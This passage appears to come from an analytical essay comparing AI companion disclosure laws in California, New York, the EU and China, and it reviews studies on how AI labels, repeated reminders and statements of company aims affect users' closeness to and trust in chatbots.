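| What the company tunes it for | "We tested several greetings and kept the one that brought most people back." | Product knowledge about the company's aims |
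| When it may change or end | "We will replace the model behind this character on 1 March." | Product knowledge about the companion's future |

Knowing one of these facts does not help much in guessing the others. The disclosures also differ in how much they could hurt the company. A company that advertises AI friends loses little by confirming that they are AI, but publishing its tests of greetings may help its competitors and annoy its customers.

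### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. The definition depends on what a system can do, not how the company sells it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, which matters to people who use one as a companion.

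SB 243 requires operators to give a clear notice that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The law sets no exact wording, and adults have no right to repeated reminders. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway. On a literal reading, an app that sells "AI girlfriends" may owe its adult users no such notice, because a reasonable person would not think the chatbot was human.

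Operators must disclose more to users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are talking to an AI and, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to show every user a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterwards. It would also have required them to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. The final law contains neither requirement.

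In September 2026, California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law and that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must tell them, in language suited to a child, that they are talking to an AI, and must repeat this periodically in long conversations.

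Adam's Law also limits what a companion may tell a child. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also try to stop it from expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. These rules aim to prevent misleading messages rather than correct them, which avoids the mixed messages of a robot that thanks someone for their affection and then denies having feelings. It is less clear whether they cover "I missed you", which implies an emotion without directly claiming one.

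California's move from SB 243 to Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in notices for children. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own notices for children don't start until 1 July. Until then, the two laws require only that children get the same notice as adults, which applies if a reasonable person would be misled.

### New York

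The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to tell every user, including adults who already know this, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice in speech or writing at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who chats for an hour every evening would get one notice a day, while someone who chats for seven hours straight would get at least three.

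New York's law, however, covers fewer products than California's. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship. To qualify, a system must also remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The act excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that its product is exempt even when a user has turned it into a romantic partner. Only the state's attorney general has express power to enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

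New York lawmakers also considered a stronger notice. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill from March of that year, would have required operators to state that the companion was a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion", in bold capitals if the notice was written. This would have told users what the companion lacks, much as the experimenter did with the robot Nao, but it would also have written a disputed claim into law. The AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues typically did not rule out that an AI could have subjective experience within a decade.

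New York adopted separate rules for children in October 2026. From 1 January 2027, the new law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion talks to someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The banned features include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency (Xinhua, 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*), and violations can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000. Providers will also have to check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which does not rely on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

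Levy describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI. In October 2026, however, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. If a court found that a company had misled customers about what its chatbot was for, other companies would have a reason to be more open about their products, even where no chatbot law requires it.

### The European Union and China

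Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers providers of any AI system intended to interact directly with people, whether a companion or a tax assistant. Providers must ensure that people are told they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, and the information must be clear and accessible to people with disabilities. Article 50 does not prescribe exact wording or require reminders.

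The notice is unnecessary if a reasonably well-informed, observant person would already find it obvious in the circumstances that they are interacting with an AI. Like California's test for adults, this exception is likely to cover many apps that openly sell AI companions. Article 50 has no separate rule for minors, although under the Act's introductory text providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. National authorities enforce the article and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

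China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with four other government departments, according to Sixth Tone. The measures prohibit services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Doubao and Qwen withdrew their user-made companions when the ban began.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 set more detailed disclosure duties for services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. Providers would have had to tell users clearly that they were talking to an AI, and repeat this in a pop-up at first use, at each new login and whenever the provider detected signs of excessive dependence. Another pop-up would have suggested a break after two hours of continuous use. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent for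 emotional companionship. Providers would also have had to handle the withdrawal of a feature properly, for example by announcing it in advance, and regulators could have suspended services that broke the rules. Any adopted version may differ from the draft.

### What the laws leave out

The table shows which of the four disclosures each law requires providers to make to users.

| Law | It is an AI | How it works or what it lacks | What the company tunes it for | When it may change or end |
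|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | No | No | No |
| California, Adam's Law (children, from July 2027) | Yes, repeated periodically | No, but it restricts false claims | No | No |
| New York, 2025 law | Yes, daily and every three hours | No | No | No |
| EU, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Yes, with repeated pop-ups | No | No | Yes, when a provider withdraws a feature |

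These laws mostly require companies to disclose that the companion is an AI, which someone who deliberately chose an AI companion already knows. None of them requires a company to tell users what it measures or rewards. A California operator could comply with SB 243 and still train its companion to favor replies that keep people writing.

Older consumer law covers part of what is missing. If a company makes a service noticeably worse for the consumer during a contract, a 2019 EU directive on digital content and services requires it to announce the change reasonably far in advance and usually to let the consumer end the contract without charge. The directive also applies to many services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money. But it is uncertain whether a colder manner would count as making a companion worse. Someone like Rui's user would probably say it does, while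 the company could point out that the app still answers every message.

Adam's Law will give people other than users some knowledge of companion products. Operators will have to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion. Large operators will also need an independent audit by 2029, with the auditor given access to all the documents the work requires. The public will get only a general summary. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including most makers of specialised companion apps, are exempt from the audits until 2032. Although a substantial change to a companion requires a new risk assessment, the law doesn't require the operator to tell the child who talks to it about the change.

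### What an AI label does at a first meeting

Kleinert and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what happens when people learn that they are talking to an AI. They recruited 492 university students in Germany, who spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some by real students and others by a language model asked to play fictional students. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from less to more overlap.

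When participants believed that their partner was human and the questions were personal, the model's answers produced more closeness than real students' answers (4.48 against 3.85). The model's answers contained more self-disclosure, perhaps because a fictional character risks nothing by confiding in a stranger. With small talk, closeness did not differ significantly.

According to the paper's full title, AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". Among participants who thought their partner was an AI, the AI and human answers did both score about 3.7, calculated from the published averages. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage over humans was not significant, so "only" overstates the evidence.

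The AI label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 and accounted for about 1.5% of the variation. People who thought they were talking to an AI still grew closer to their partner. Their closeness rose by 1.03 points between a few introductory questions and the end of the conversation, compared with 1.21 points among the others. This implies that the two groups already differed by about 0.27 points before the personal questions began, which is more than half of the final difference. The label seems to have lowered closeness at the start more than it slowed its growth afterwards.

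Participants also wrote about 8% less when they believed their partner was an AI, and people who wrote less felt less close. The AI label may therefore have reduced closeness partly by leading people to write less, although the study did not vary how much they wrote.

Even a label that people do not believe can affect how they talk. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and attributed more mind to him, although most suspected that both were chatbots. However, they rated D12 slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions in their answers to it.

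These results come from only 22 participants and need to be replicated. Participants may also have acted in line with an introduction because they thought the researchers wanted them to. If the effect is real, a human name and backstory can influence people even when they know they are talking to an AI. A notice that a companion is an AI would then have to counteract everything else in the app that presents it as a person. None of the notices in the table would stop a company from giving its companion a human name such as Sam.

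### Why the effect may not carry over to companion users

In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, the label determined whether a student thought she was writing to another student or to a machine. A Replika user downloaded the app to talk to an AI, so a notice can at most remind her that she is doing so. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a daily notice would reduce a user's attachment.

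Companion users have also chosen to talk to a machine. Some of the label's average effect probably came from students who dislike the idea of confiding in one, and such people rarely install a companion app. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people who had mental health problems or were in therapy. That was sensible in an experiment that deceives people, but it leaves out some of the people lawmakers most want to protect.

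A year of conversations could strengthen or weaken the effect of a disclosure notice. A long-standing user remembers being comforted, and a single sentence may do little to outweigh those memories. But she may also have more false impressions that a notice could correct, particularly if she has come to think the companion waits for her.

The wording of the notices also limits their effect. New York's notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human. Someone who believes her companion is a conscious machine can agree with that statement, as Blake Lemoine could have about LaMDA. The survey Shevlin cites suggests that such users are not rare.

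### Whether reminders protect lonely users or hurt them

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that repeated reminders may do harm. People who seek out a companion generally know it is not human, and some confide in it because it is not human and will not judge them. Reminding them may not weaken the bond. If someone feels that nobody else supports her, being told again that her companion is not a person may be painful, and could leave her lonelier and just as attached. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out which reminders help and when a service should hold them back.

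Defenders of reminders can accept that users already know they are talking to an AI. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reports an argument by Bores, a New York lawmaker, that people can know a companion is an AI and still begin to respond to it as they would to a person. In his view, the notice interrupts the process by which some people develop feelings for the companion. His argument relies on the difference between knowing a fact and having it in mind.

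Bores and his critics also seem to have different users in mind. A notice in the first week could help someone keep some distance from a companion she has just met. After two years, she is already attached, so the same notice may prevent little but could still hurt her. Both predictions could therefore be right, in which case New York's schedule is a poor fit because it gives new and long-standing users the same notices.

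The experiments with Nao offer some support to each side. An adult's explanation of what the robot lacked made little difference to how close children felt to it, but they felt less close when the robot explained this itself. Neither result shows whether the explanation made a lonely child feel worse.

The Chinese draft would have sharpened the disagreement because it tied reminders to signs of excessive dependence. If Bores is right, this is when a user most needs an interruption, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument implies that it is probably also when a reminder is most likely to hurt. A provider could reduce this risk by having the pop-up suggest a person to call, instead of only telling the user that she is alone with a program.

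California's reminder for minors combines two messages, that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. If children chatted less after seeing it, nobody could tell which message was responsible. A companion service could find out by randomly assigning users to three groups:

- People who see a notice that the companion is an AI only when they sign up.
- People who get the reminders that New York requires.
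- People who get interruptions at the same times, but with only a suggestion to take a break.

Researchers would measure attachment, loneliness and hours of use over several months, separately for new and long-standing users. If the suggestion to take a break reduced use as much as New York's reminder did, without making anyone lonelier, it would be the better choice. Comparison with the first group would show whether either interruption had any effect. Because New York's law requires the reminders for everyone, the trial would need the state's permission or would have to recruit users in other states.

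Users may also stop reading a notice that they see every day. A trial of a few weeks could miss this, so researchers would have to check after several months whether people still noticed it. Adam's Law avoids the problem for children by limiting a session to one hour and total use to two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. These limits work whether or not the child reads anything, but they may not change what she knows or feels.

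### Telling people what an AI is trying to do

A notice about a companion's aims would give users knowledge they usually lack. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) came close to testing such a notice in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. They told each of 310 people that a chatbot for mental health support had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. All three groups used the same systems, either one based on the language model GPT-3 or a simple rule-based program like ELIZA, so only the description differed between groups.

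People who heard that the chatbot was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. With GPT-3, people who expected a caring chatbot also wrote more warmly as the conversation went on, and the chatbot did too. Conversations became more negative when people expected a manipulative chatbot. The effect was weaker with the rule-based program, which could not adapt its tone as well.

About 88% of participants who were told the chatbot was caring came to see it that way, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. A warning about a chatbot's aims may therefore have to overcome the impression made by its friendly replies, while a reassuring description fits that impression.

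This is a problem for any law that requires companies to describe their aims in their own words. A company would naturally write that its companion cares about users' wellbeing, and the experiment suggests that many people would believe it and trust the companion more. The law could require specific facts instead. A company might have to state that it rewards the model for replies that users answer, or that it compares versions by how many people return the next day. Users could draw their own conclusions, and an auditor could compare the statement with the company's records.

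It is uncertain how much difference such facts would make. Pataranutaporn and colleagues invented the chatbot's motives, and their participants were using it for the first time. Most of Day's users still believed it adapted to them even after seeing its real goals. An attached user might likewise accept that the company rewards replies that keep her talking, but decide that her own companion means well anyway.

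Telling users when a companion may change or end can be useful even if it leaves their beliefs and feelings unchanged, because they can save their conversations, say goodbye or choose a different service before they become attached. A company would also find it harder to give a flattering account of a date than of its motives. A law could require a minimum notice period for users, like the 60 days that Anthropic already guarantees its API customers, with an exception for companions that are putting people in danger. Providers could also state, before anyone signs up, how long they promise to keep the current version available, or that they make no such promise.
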